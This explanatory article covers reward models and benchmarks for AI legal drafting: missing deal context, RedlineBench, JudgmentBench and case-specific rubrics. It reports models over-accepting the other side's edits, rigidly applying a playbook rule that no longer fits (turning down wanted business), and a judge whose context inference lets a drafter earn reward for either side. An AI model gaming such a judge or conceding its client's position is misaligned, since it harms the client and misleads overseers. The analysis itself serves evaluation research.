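For the caps, the cautious ranking puts B first, because B's worst score is 4 and the others' is 1. B is a sensible default when nobody can find out more. But DPL cannot identify which clause a particular client needs. It predicts that A is either excellent or terrible, and its input still lacks the fact that would determine which. DPL's output can only show a developer, or a drafting model in use, that this is a clause to ask about.

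### Wrong about the clause or wrong about the deal

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) supply the missing context by splitting preference modeling into two steps, first identifying the context and then judging the options in that context. They show that the model's error can't exceed the sum of the errors from the two steps.

Let Δ be the true difference in quality between two drafts, and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. If the client's actual deal is c, and the model assumes it is ĉ, then

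|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the deal. The second is how much its score changes because it scores the provision for the wrong deal.

If the client is the customer, the true ratings of caps A and C are 1 and 5, a difference of −4. Given the client's role, the model would rate them 2 and 5, a difference of −3. That is an error of 1, from slightly misjudging the clause. Without that information, the model rates the caps as if the client were the supplier, giving them 5 and 1, a difference of +4. The second term is the gap between −3 and +4, which is 7. The total error is therefore 8, nearly all of it due to the wrong assumption about the client.

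These errors need different remedies. A model that correctly identifies its client as a payroll customer but still treats twelve months' fees as enough needs better legal judgment, which developers can teach with labels from lawyers who have read the deal brief. A model that would choose well for a customer but mistakes its client for the supplier needs a better brief, or needs to ask whom it is working for, and more legal training would do little to help. If the drafts differ only because one cites the wrong clause number, the model would choose the same draft for either client, so a wrong guess about the deal does no harm.

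Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators' time may be better spent describing contexts than ranking answers to vague requests. But they note that a context could be so specific that it names the preferred answer. If a brief includes the instruction "use a $2 million cap for leaked data", the drafts are easy to judge, but a lawyer has already done the hard part by working out the amount.

### Pairs in which the preference reverses

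The two-step method works only if a model changes its judgment when the context changes. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in matched pairs. In one pair, the user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer focuses on nutrition and history, the other on economics. The first is better for a student preparing a nutrition project, and the second is better for a student entering a business competition. Because each answer is the better one in only one of the two contexts, a model that ignores context can't score above 50%.

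They described the context in two ways. A "criterion" states which features the answer should have, like a playbook. A "scenario" describes the situation, like a deal brief, and the model has to infer what follows from it.

| Reward model | No context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
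| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after training on such pairs | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The untrained models did much worse when they had to infer the criteria from a situation. Training closed most of that gap, at least on examples from the same source. On a dataset by other researchers, training raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%, a smaller but more convincing gain.

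Models also failed to follow instructions that contradicted their usual standard of quality. When the context called for bad examples and specified that poor answers should score higher, the small version of Llama 3 Instruct still matched the original preferences 70% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. Lawyers sometimes have to give instructions that look wrong out of context, such as "accept the low cap, because no other supplier can start in January".

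Pitis and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary users, had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers for each, and tested whether a model could infer a profile from some of those choices. With no profile, the trained Mistral model predicted 53% of the choices correctly. Accuracy rose to 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. A model might learn a firm's house style in the same way, because those preferences persist from one contract to the next. But it can't infer the supplier's insurance limit or the number of other bidders from past choices, because these can change with each deal.

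These models are old now. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to be easy to judge once the context was known, and in a check of 100 examples of each type, people agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time. A contract version would be harder, because experienced lawyers often disagree about a cap even with the same brief.

### Can a capable model infer the deal?

A good model may be able to work out the deal without a label for it. For example, the request may mention payroll data, and the attached draft may name the client.

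Siththaranjan and colleagues found evidence for this by accident. In their chatbot data, most of the prompts that raters had judged for harm were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and most of those judged for helpfulness were ordinary questions. The reward models could infer the "hidden" context from the type of prompt and learned to apply the matching standard. To study the effects of hidden context, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. This is encouraging for developers of drafting models. If lawyers label clauses alongside full requests and whole contracts, a reward model can learn that payroll contracts need higher caps without a field marked "payroll". Arbel and Hoffman's test, in which models predicted hidden clauses from the rest of a contract, also suggests that models can use this context.

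Partial inference also helps. Suppose the contract's text makes it 90% likely that the client is the customer. The mean ratings become 1.4 for A, 4.0 for B and 4.6 for C, so C ranks first by both mean rating and comparisons, and it is the right choice nine times out of ten. At 70%, C still ranks first by comparisons, but its mean falls to 3.8, which makes B the safer choice. C has the higher mean only when the probability exceeds 75%.

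A model can't infer the deal when different deals produce the same documents. Suppose the payroll customer with four other bidders and the one with a January deadline and no alternative send the same draft contract with the same request, "Please revise the liability cap for us." The first should hold out for $2 million and the second should accept three times the annual fees, but neither document mentions the other bidders. Since the model receives the same input both times, it has no basis for giving the two clients different answers, however capable it is. The best it can do is estimate how common each situation is, which is the problem it started with. The same problem arises when the documents omit the supplier's insurance limit, a concession the client has already promised by telephone, or a finance director's preference to pay more rather than carry any risk.

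Inferring the deal from the draft under evaluation is riskier still. A judge might reasonably infer from clause C, which has no cap, that a customer's lawyer wrote it, and score it highly as a customer's clause. It could likewise score A highly as a supplier's clause. Because each draft would be judged against a deal inferred from its own terms, the drafting model would get a good reward whichever side it wrote for. The judge needs information about which side the client is on from a source the drafting model can't alter.

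A model's answer reflects some default context even when the prompt gives none. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found signs that models' default answers to vague questions suited users in rich Western countries better than other users, although its evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this. A drafting model's default client might be a large American company, because such companies file so many of the public contracts.

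The model can instead ask about the deal. Malaviya and colleagues had models write follow-up questions for 1,881 vague requests, such as "Do you have hypertension?" for a user who wanted to know whether coffee was healthy. People who checked a sample of the questions considered about 76% of them important. When evaluators also saw answers to such questions, agreement rose by roughly three to ten percentage points among model judges and three to five among people, and in some cases a different model was rated better. The requests were everyday ones, but a legal-drafting model could ask the same kind of question, such as "Which side are you on?" or "What is the most you could lose?"

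### Recent reward models that take context

Developers now have more ways to give a reward model context. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that scores answers against any principle stated in plain language, including several criteria in order of priority, and introduces a benchmark for this ability. A playbook could serve as such a principle. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead steers a model with example choices and represents how uncertain its predictions are. In principle, a developer could then distinguish a well-supported estimate that 60% of lawyers would choose A from the same estimate based on very little evidence.

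*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) models a person's stable preferences separately from the effect of context, so that a robot needn't relearn everything in each new situation. When a stove gets hot, for example, a person's preference for safety stays the same, but distance from the stove becomes more important. This approach carries over in part to contracts. A payroll customer and a room-booking customer both want to recover their losses, but the data they store determines how much a carve-out for leaks matters. The approach fits less well when the drafter switches sides, because the supplier and the customer want opposite things from the same clause.

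Supplying context doesn't guarantee that a model uses it properly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave reward models a user's past choices, then swapped the labels on the accepted and rejected answers. This reversed the user's apparent tastes, but the models kept 86% of the predictions they had originally got right. The examples had sharply raised the models' accuracy in training, so the models were using them, but had probably picked up their topics without learning which answers the user liked. If a firm supplied fifty of its past redlines, a model with this fault might learn that the firm cares about liability caps, but not whether it wants them higher or lower.

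One remedy turns each past choice into a small change to the model's weights that shifts it towards the accepted answer and away from the rejected one. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

Current drafting models have a related weakness. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a user's standing preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. In one test, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In the second situation, the user has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply for both situations from a list, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere later.

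Across 1,227 such pairs, the models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and wrote two suitable answers in only 4% to 18%. These figures leave out hedged answers, such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company". A lawyer might welcome a hedged answer about a liability cap, so the results may slightly understate how useful the models would be for drafting. Still, a model drafting a contract could make the same mistake by applying the playbook's rule "never accept less than twenty-four months' fees" even after the brief has explained that the client has no other supplier.

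Legal reward models have improved too, mostly on tasks that have a right answer. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,331 human-checked pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Its writing tasks are indictments, defense pleadings, prosecutors' recommendations and reports on similar cases. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, and 91.8% when given a reference answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 39,000 legal comparisons raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 79.0% with one method and lowered it with another. Giving the original model the reference answer instead raised its accuracy to 82.3%, but a liability cap has no reference answer until someone decides what the client needs.

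*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separates criteria that a program can score from the answer alone, such as whether the wording resembles Chinese court documents, from those that also require the question, such as whether the answer covers the relevant facts. That division would suit contracts, but the paper's "context" is the text of the legal question, and it doesn't vary the facts of the client's deal behind that question.

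The most useful legal research for contracts may be on when a model should say it lacks the information to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it. In half of the versions, they removed that passage and left only distracting ones, so the preferred response became a statement that the material was insufficient. Training on these comparisons, together with similar general ones, improved accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points, and some of the benefit carried over to American housing law. Models supplied all the labels, so lawyers might not agree with them.

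None of these studies tests contract drafting. None keeps the request and the set of clauses fixed, changes the client's side or the size of the possible loss, and checks whether a reward model changes its choice as a lawyer would. A developer could use existing methods to do this, writing a pair of briefs under which lawyers reverse their preference between caps A and C, as Pitis and colleagues did with pizza essays. The developer could then follow Franzone and colleagues by deleting the sentence that identifies the client and rewarding the model for asking who the client is.

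## Labels tied to one side of a negotiation

A lawyer who has the deal brief, the client's playbook and the current draft can judge whether a change is right for this client at this point in the negotiation, which is a narrower question than whether the clause is good. If the payroll customer hopes to end up with a liability cap of $2 million, that figure is too low as an opening request, because the supplier will probably bargain it down. Two rounds later, with the supplier offering $1.5 million and the January deadline close, the same figure may settle the matter. The lawyer should therefore rate the sentence lower in the first round than in the third. Sometimes it is best to leave a flawed clause alone, and a star rating can't record that a clumsy notbices clause might deserve two stars but not be worth an argument.

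RedlineBench, which Crosby and micro1 released in June 2026, is a public test built on labels tied to one side of a negotiation. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) describes Crosby as a New York law firm that is built around AI and works on contracts for fixed fees. micro1 sells AI developers training data produced by human experts.

### Three deals, four turns each

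The test simulates deals in which AgentCo, a fictional start-up, sells AI software for human resources departments to much larger companies. AgentCo would host the software, and each customer would pay to use it.

| Deal | Starting document | First to edit | Size and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The template of the customer, LargeCo | AgentCo | A pilot |
| 2 | AgentCo's own template | LargeCo | A pilot |
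| 3 | A services agreement from the customer, GiantCo, which AgentCo must adapt for software | AgentCo | About ten times larger, and a deal AgentCo must win |

Attorneys played both sides of each deal, alternating for four turns. On each turn, an attorney edited the contract with tracked changes and wrote weighted pass-or-fail criteria for the most important decisions. The tracked changes alone would not have been enough, because they show what the attorney edited but often not why the issue mattered. An attorney might make thirty changes but be willing to delay the deal over only two.

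The criteria fall under five dimensions. The last column gives the range of scores for the four models that Crosby and micro1 tested.

| Dimension | A typical fault | Share of criteria | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal correctness | New wording conflicts with another clause | 25.7% | 44–49% |
| Adherence to commercial context | The draft ignores a budget limit or a go-live date | 33.4% | 45–52% |
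| Negotiation quality | The drafter concedes a key term too easily | 17.0% | 41–51% |
| Predicting what the other side will accept | The drafter proposes an obvious non-starter | 10.2% | 45–57% |
| Deal-closing orientation | Minor edits prolong the negotiation | 13.7% | 83–86% |

RedlineBench tests a model one turn at a time. The model receives the current document, a brief and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's, and edits the document directly. A program converts the edits to text, and three LLM judges vote on whether the edits meet each criterion. Every turn starts from a document that attorneys produced, so a model that gives away too much on the first turn never has to negotiate from the weaker position it created. RedlineBench therefore scores separate moves rather than a model's conduct of a whole negotiation.

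The twelve combinations of three deals and four turns count equally towards the overall score, so the opening turn determines a quarter of the score despite having only 14.7% of the criteria.

### What the attorneys agreed on

If one attorney had written all the criteria, a model could lose points just for differing from that attorney's style. Crosby and micro1 therefore had several attorneys independently write the opening redlines for each deal. Other attorneys replied to those redlines, so the deal branched into several negotiations, each with its own drafts and criteria.

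To measure agreement, micro1 groups criteria from the same deal and turn if they concern the same section or family of clauses and push it in the same general direction. The consensus score for a group is:

consensus = attorney recurrence × criterion weight × consistency of direction

In a hypothetical example, three of four attorneys ask for a higher liability cap and give the point an average weight of 8. If recurrence is the share of attorneys who raise the point, and all three want the same change, the score is 0.75 × 8 × 1 = 6. An uptime target that one attorney raises with a weight of 4 scores 0.25 × 4 × 1 = 1.

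The attorneys agreed most on the opening turn. In deal 2, several of them independently changed the fees section in the same direction, and in deal 3 they did the same with the limitation of liability. They agreed less on later turns. In deal 1, the two sides argued heavily over the promised uptime, but the attorneys' criteria differed more on whether uptime was central to the turn.

The early agreement fits the view that much disagreement comes from missing context, since these attorneys represented the same side, had the same brief and document, and agreed on what to challenge. But this is weak evidence because no group worked without the brief. Most commercial lawyers would probably question a liability clause in the other side's template whatever they knew about the deal.

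The drop on later turns is harder to interpret. After the opening, attorneys on different branches were responding to different redlines, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the documents. Trade-offs could also lower the score. If one attorney concedes uptime to get a higher cap and another does the reverse, both may have found a good bargain for the client, but their edits would show no consensus when compared section by section. Having five attorneys respond to the same third-turn document would show how much they actually disagree.

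High consensus on a clause also doesn't determine its wording. If one attorney raises a cap to $1 million and another raises it to $3 million, they would count as agreeing because both raised it, although the client cares most about the amount.

### Low scores on the opening turn

| Model | Overall | Supplier's side | Customer's side | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
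| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 48.2% | 52.9% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 43.2% | 51.3% | 22.6% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 43.0% | 47.3% | 21.9% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 40.3% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 58.8% |

The other models' scores are averages of three runs, but Claude Fable 5 had only one run because Crosby and micro1 lost access to it, so its lead of about two points over Gemini 3.5 Flash may not mean much.

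All four models did worst on the opening turn, where the attorneys agreed most. On that turn, a model receives a clean template and has to decide which clauses deserve attention, whereas by the second turn the other side's edits mark the disputed passages. The models' scores also fell to between 30% and 40% on the criteria with the highest consensus, so they weren't losing points only for departing from one attorney's preferences. These two findings overlap heavily because many of the high-consensus criteria come from the opening turn.

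Every model scored lower for the supplier than for the customer, by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points. In micro1's view, this matches the real difficulty of AgentCo's position, since its lawyers have to defend the playbook with little leverage and without endangering the sale. The order of the turns offers a simpler explanation. AgentCo makes the difficult opening move in two of the three deals, and the customer in only one. If a model's score depended only on the turn and not on the side, the expected gap would be:

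supplier − customer = (T₁ + T₃ − T₂ − T₄) / 6

Here T₁ to T₄ are the model's average scores on the four turns. For GPT-5.5, the formula predicts a gap of (30.3 + 58.5 − 55.3 − 58.3) / 6, or −4.1 points (actual −4.7). It predicts −4.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (actual −4.3), −6.2 for Claude Fable 5 (actual −8.1) and −6.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 (actual −8.4). The order of play could therefore account for at least three-quarters of each gap. A developer who took the raw gaps to mean that the models were weak at representing suppliers might buy more supplier-side labels, when the models mainly needed practice at opening a negotiation.

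### Accepting too much and rewriting too much

After the other side makes edits, some criteria require the model to accept an edit and others require it to reject one. Across turns, the models passed 80% to 99% of the acceptance criteria but only 6% to 50% of the rejection criteria. A model that left every edit in place would show a more extreme version of this pattern, passing nearly all of the acceptance criteria and none of the rejection criteria.

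This explains the high scores for deal-closing, where many criteria reward acceptance. It may also explain some of the improvement after the opening turn, since a clean template has no edits to accept.

The largest gap came on the second turn of deal 3, where Claude Opus 4.8 passed 98% of the acceptance criteria and 6.6% of the rejection criteria. micro1 attributes the larger gaps in deal 3 to the instruction that AgentCo must win the deal. But AgentCo opens deal 3, so GiantCo, a big customer with much less reason to concede, takes the second turn. Unless GiantCo's brief also urged agreement, the model was conceding points for a client that didn't need to concede them. The bias also appeared in deals 1 and 2, where neither side was told to agree.

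Artificial Lawyer reports that Crosby also found human lawyers were better at finding "new routes to resolution", while AI tools tended to get stuck in their initial positions. A weak negotiator can have this fault and also accept too much. If the payroll customer wants $4 million and the supplier offers $120,000, such a negotiator might repeat the demand or accept the offer without suggesting a separate limit for leaked data.

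The models' edits were also much longer than the attorneys'. A lawyer can double the payroll supplier's cap by replacing "twelve" with "twenty-four", and the other side will see at once what changed. A model that replaces the whole paragraph forces the other side to reread all of it, even if the effect is the same.

| Drafter | Edits per task | Edits per changed paragraph | Average length in characters | Edits affecting at least 30% of a paragraph |
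|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 29.5 | 3.10 | 101 | 51.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.6 | 1.20 | 318 | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | 1.06 | 464 | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.0 | 1.11 | 510 | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1 | 1.06 | 518 | 72.8% |

Dividing the first column by the second shows roughly how widely each drafter spread its changes. The attorneys changed nine or ten paragraphs per task, and GPT-5.5 changed about 24. GPT-5.5's edits totaled nearly 14,000 characters per task, compared with about 3,000 for the attorneys. The overall score doesn't include these measurements, so the top-ranked model's redlines would probably also take the other side longest to read. Using the score as a reward would not directly encourage shorter edits.

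Fireworks AI reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 49.3% on RedlineBench. It also reports a score of 55.5% for Harvey's Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that Fireworks helped train further on legal work. Harvey ran Tenet with Crosby's standard setup, so its score should be comparable with the earlier ones. Later general-purpose models might or might not do better. On a different legal test, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Vals AI reports scores of 16.25% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 12.92% for Kimi K3 and 9.17% for Claude Opus 5.5.

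### How far the scores can be trusted

RedlineBench covers one type of contract and one invented supplier. Each side's attorneys worked from a written brief and playbook, whereas real clients give incomplete instructions, change their minds and forget to mention promises they made by telephone. The three deals also can't show which fact changed an attorney's judgment, because deal 3 differs from deal 1 in size, urgency and type of document. Testing every combination of two sizes, two levels of urgency and two types of document would take eight deals.

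The criteria come from each attorney's own redline, so it is hard to know what a score of 50% means. An attorney's redline should pass nearly all the criteria written to match it, but an equally good attorney might raise different issues and fail half of them. micro1 concludes that models remain well short of attorney-grade work, and the acceptance bias and long edits support that. The overall percentage would be stronger evidence if human lawyers were scored too. The branches make this possible, since the judges could score one attorney's opening redline against the criteria another attorney wrote for the same turn. It would also help to know how often the three LLM judges agree with attorneys.

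The branches also contain another kind of label, the other side's reply. When an attorney proposes a $2 million cap, the opposing attorney accepts it, rejects it or makes a counteroffer on the next turn. That reply tests whether the proposal was realistic more directly than the first attorney's guess does, although it comes from a single opponent in a simulation.

Both organizations have a commercial interest in the subject. If developers conclude that they need more attorney-written criteria, micro1 could sell them. Crosby charges by the document and advertises turnaround times of under an hour, according to *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. A firm with that business might value closing quickly more than a client facing a $4 million loss would. Crosby is also funding two research fellows with OpenAI, whose model ranked first.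 These interests don't make the criteria wrong, but it matters who decides what counts as good negotiation. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), which tests bargaining strategies in simulated games, similarly concludes that how effective a behavior looks depends partly on the evaluation's assumptions.

### The price of each added fact

Adding context to labels is expensive because each new fact multiplies the number of briefs. Suppose a developer wants ratings for a clause from two sides, at three levels of possible loss and three levels of bargaining power, over four turns. That requires 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 briefs. If two lawyers each spend fifteen minutes on every brief for each of twenty clauses, the work takes 720 hours and costs $396,000 at $550 an hour. Adding five possible governing laws raises the number of briefs to 360 and the cost to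 $1.98 million.

A model may also learn little about other deals from labels this specific. The label "Accept GiantCo's uptime target on the third turn" is useful for GiantCo's contract, but a model could learn from it to concede uptime targets generally. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced 500 tasks covering various contract types and negotiation stages. If those tasks were spread evenly across ten types and four stages, each combination would have twelve or thirteen tasks, before dividing them further by the client's side or the stakes.

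The multiplication exaggerates the problem because a model doesn't need a label for every brief. If each fact always moved the rating by the same amount, a developer could describe all 360 cases with a starting rating and 12 adjustments per clause. But some adjustments depend on the side. A larger possible loss, for example, makes a low cap worse for the customer and more valuable to the supplier. Still, many facts have no effect on a particular clause, so lawyers can focus on cases where they expect a fact to reverse the decision, and rate the rest from the text.

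A client's lasting preferences also need recording only once. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Crosby* describes how Crosby builds a knowledge base of each customer's legal preferences. Making such a record takes little effort per contract if it is used for hundreds of them.

A simulation can test price bargaining without human labels. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests models in two-party price negotiations and uses the simulated environment to check their performance. It leaves negotiations over several issues, and comparisons with people, to later work. Testing models on contract negotiation requires both, because someone first has to decide how much extra liability a longer subscription is worth.

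### Playbooks as a shortcut

With a playbook, raters need a few rules instead of many facts. The software company from the hospital deal may have considered its insurance, profits and appetite for risk when it set its ceiling of twenty-four months' fees, but a rater with the playbook can judge whether a draft is acceptable without knowing any of them. The company also reveals less about its finances, although it would still want to hide the ceiling from its customers.

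There are good reasons to train a model to follow such rules closely. The client bears the loss and is entitled to decide how much risk to take. Two lawyers who apply the same rule will usually give the same label, and anyone can later check the label against the rule. A company that signs hundreds of contracts may value predictable terms more than a slightly better bargain in each. It won't want a model to exceed the company's ceiling just because a deal looks attractive.

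But labels that record only compliance don't show a model when a rule no longer fits. Suppose the hospital asks the software company for a cap of thirty months' fees and offers to sign for five years instead of one. Under the playbook, the company's lawyer must refuse. An experienced lawyer would call the client, because whoever set the ceiling probably had one-year contracts in mind. The rule may also be out of date if the company has since bought more insurance. In both cases, raters who applied the playbook correctly would teach the model to turn down business the client wanted.

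A model may not follow rules even when it has them in writing. The models in RedlineBench had a playbook and a brief on every turn but scored only 45% to 52% on adherence to commercial context. The criteria cover failures such as contradicting explicit instructions and offering fallbacks outside the stated limits, so the models would improve if they followed their instructions more closely.

A developer can get most of the benefit of playbooks by asking the client to write a reason beside each important rule, such as "twenty-four months, because our insurance pays up to $2 million". Raters can then decide whether to apply the rule or refer the matter to the client. The correct label for the hospital's offer would be to refer it to the client and note the proposed five-year term. A model trained on such labels would still refuse thirty months in an ordinary one-year deal.

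## Comparing two drafts or scoring against a rubric

The developer has to decide what the lawyer should record after reading the deal brief. The usual options are a pairwise comparison and a rubric score.

Suppose a lawyer for the payroll customer has to judge two drafts of the supplier's liability clause. Draft A raises the limit for leaked data to $2 million but bars claims made more than five days after the leak. Draft B sets the limit at $1.5 million and has no deadline. Another lawyer has already written a rubric that gives four points for a limit of at least $2 million, two for making clear whether the limit applies to each claim or to all claims together, and one for correct cross-references. If both drafts meet the last two criteria, A scores seven and B scores three. But a careful lawyer would choose B, because the customer might not discover a leak for months, and by then A would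 bar the claim.

The rubric's score is easy to explain but wrong, because the rubric's author didn't foresee a deadline. The comparison results in the right choice of draft, but the label is only "B", so a reward model trained on it could wrongly learn that customers' lawyers prefer a limit of $1.5 million to one of $2 million.

### The JudgmentBench experiment

Yang and colleagues, from Stanford, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI, tested both methods with one pool of 51 lawyers. Eleven were volunteers from two large American law firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI. They had a median of ten years' experience. Of the 30 tasks, 16 were transactional and 14 concerned litigation.

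Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the work that the lawyers judged. The prompt specified "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work in six respects: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote fifty versions of the work for each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely read the same text.

For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one at each level, without being told which was which. The lawyer either scored all three against the task's rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task, and nobody used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

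| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order (random order: 0) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order (chance: 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scoring, even though each one involves two texts. The rubric scoring times also exclude the time spent writing the rubrics.

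When lawyers chose between the same two quality levels, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others' choices 66.2% of the time, and any two lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, two of them would agree in 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of cases. The observed agreement is therefore close to what a modest shared preference for the higher level would produce. These rates don't measure how often the lawyers would agree about identical drafts.

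### Why the two measures differ so much

The correlation of 0.908 describes the combined judgment of many lawyers, while the 66.9% describes one lawyer's choice. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right two-thirds of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of 17 will be right about 92% of the time. The actual results were close to this, with the combined comparisons putting "good" above "intermediate" in 93% of tasks, "excellent" above "good" in 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97%.

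Combining rubric scores helps only if the rubric rewards the right things. If the rubric for the payroll contract wrongly gives draft A more points than draft B, having a hundred lawyers apply it will make the wrong result look more certain. In JudgmentBench, average rubric scores put two levels in the right order in 53% to 60% of tasks. They did worst on transactional work, where their correlation with the intended order was −0.094, slightly worse than random. Comparisons had a correlation of 0.858 on the same tasks.

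A developer who wants to know which of two models drafts better can rely on the total of many comparisons. A single comparison is much weaker evidence, because one in three is wrong by this study's standard.

### Length and tied criteria

Length could have influenced the lawyers' choices. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level output was also the longer one, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. But the lawyers didn't always pick the longer text, or they would have matched the intended order far more often than 66.9% of the time.

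To test this, Yang and colleagues took 300 of the original pairs, kept the excellent output, and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer. Twelve of the original lawyers judged the new pairs. They had chosen the excellent output 70.3% of the time before, and now chose it 43.7% of the time. A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

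after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. The original result was 20.3 percentage points above chance, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. With outputs of equal length, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments, and nobody scored the new pairs with rubrics. The 7 points not explained by length are also an imprecise estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 13.2.

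Some of the length effect may reflect real quality, because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. But extra length is usually a drawback in a contract, as with the models' long edits in RedlineBench. Training a reward model on comparisons like these could encourage longer drafts.

The rubrics had a different weakness, which was that they often gave the same score to outputs at different levels. Yang and colleagues found ties in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Excellent outputs beat intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and lost in 10.5%. Many of the criteria reward an output for covering a point, and a capable model presumably covers most of the expected points even when its prompt asks for intermediate work. Two liability clauses could both earn full marks for a $2 million limit, even if one is much easier to understand. Yang and colleagues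 acknowledge that other rubrics might have done better.

### What the experiment doesn't test

Only one of the 30 tasks, revising an indemnification clause, required contract wording. The others required work such as memos, checklists, summaries and legal research. Lawyers might judge a clause quite differently from a memo, because they can often read both versions of a clause in a minute and check every word.

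A bigger limitation is that the prompts for the quality levels varied how thorough and precise an output was, but not how well it suited the client. All three versions of the indemnification clause were supposed to favor the same party. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether either method would help lawyers distinguish a well-written cap of $120,000 from an equally well-written cap of $2 million.

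The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real draft may be precise but incomplete. In a follow-up with mixed qualities, comparisons recovered the intended order 58% of the time and rubrics 45%, but GPT-5.4 did all the judging.

Lawyers with at least twenty years in practice matched the intended order least often, choosing the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may have less patience with long answers, may value things that the prompts didn't vary, or may have been less careful. The explanation matters because their judgment is the most expensive to collect.

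Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of label, so comparisons could measure quality better and still be worse for training. The paper cites work outside law in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards.

### Rubrics written for one case

A rubric can include deal context if its author writes it for a particular case. Two recent Chinese benchmarks use case-specific rubrics on a large scale, although neither covers contract negotiation.

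*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 questions, most of them from real requests for legal advice and the rest in the style of bar exams. Experts wrote a reference answer for each question and then a list of criteria, about 19 per question and 12,337 in total. Each criterion covers one requirement that an answer either meets or doesn't, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. Three experts worked on each question, and the researchers merged their criteria.

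The experts each earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 each. Only 649 passed the later checks, which raised the cost to about $237 per passing question, or $12.50 per criterion.

One of those checks would need care with contracts. Chen and colleagues had three models of different sizes answer each question, and flagged the rubric if the larger models didn't score clearly higher. This can reveal vague criteria. But a larger model might write a more polished liability cap that favors the wrong side, and a rubric that rightly gave it a lower score would then look faulty. In LexRubric, experts had to approve any resulting changes, which reduces this risk.

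For *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 39 experts write 850 questions with about 12,500 criteria. Each question took an average of three hours, including the reference answer. A lawyer working at JudgmentBench's median speed could make about 94 comparisons in that time. The rubric may still be the better use of expert time, because an LLM judge can reuse it.

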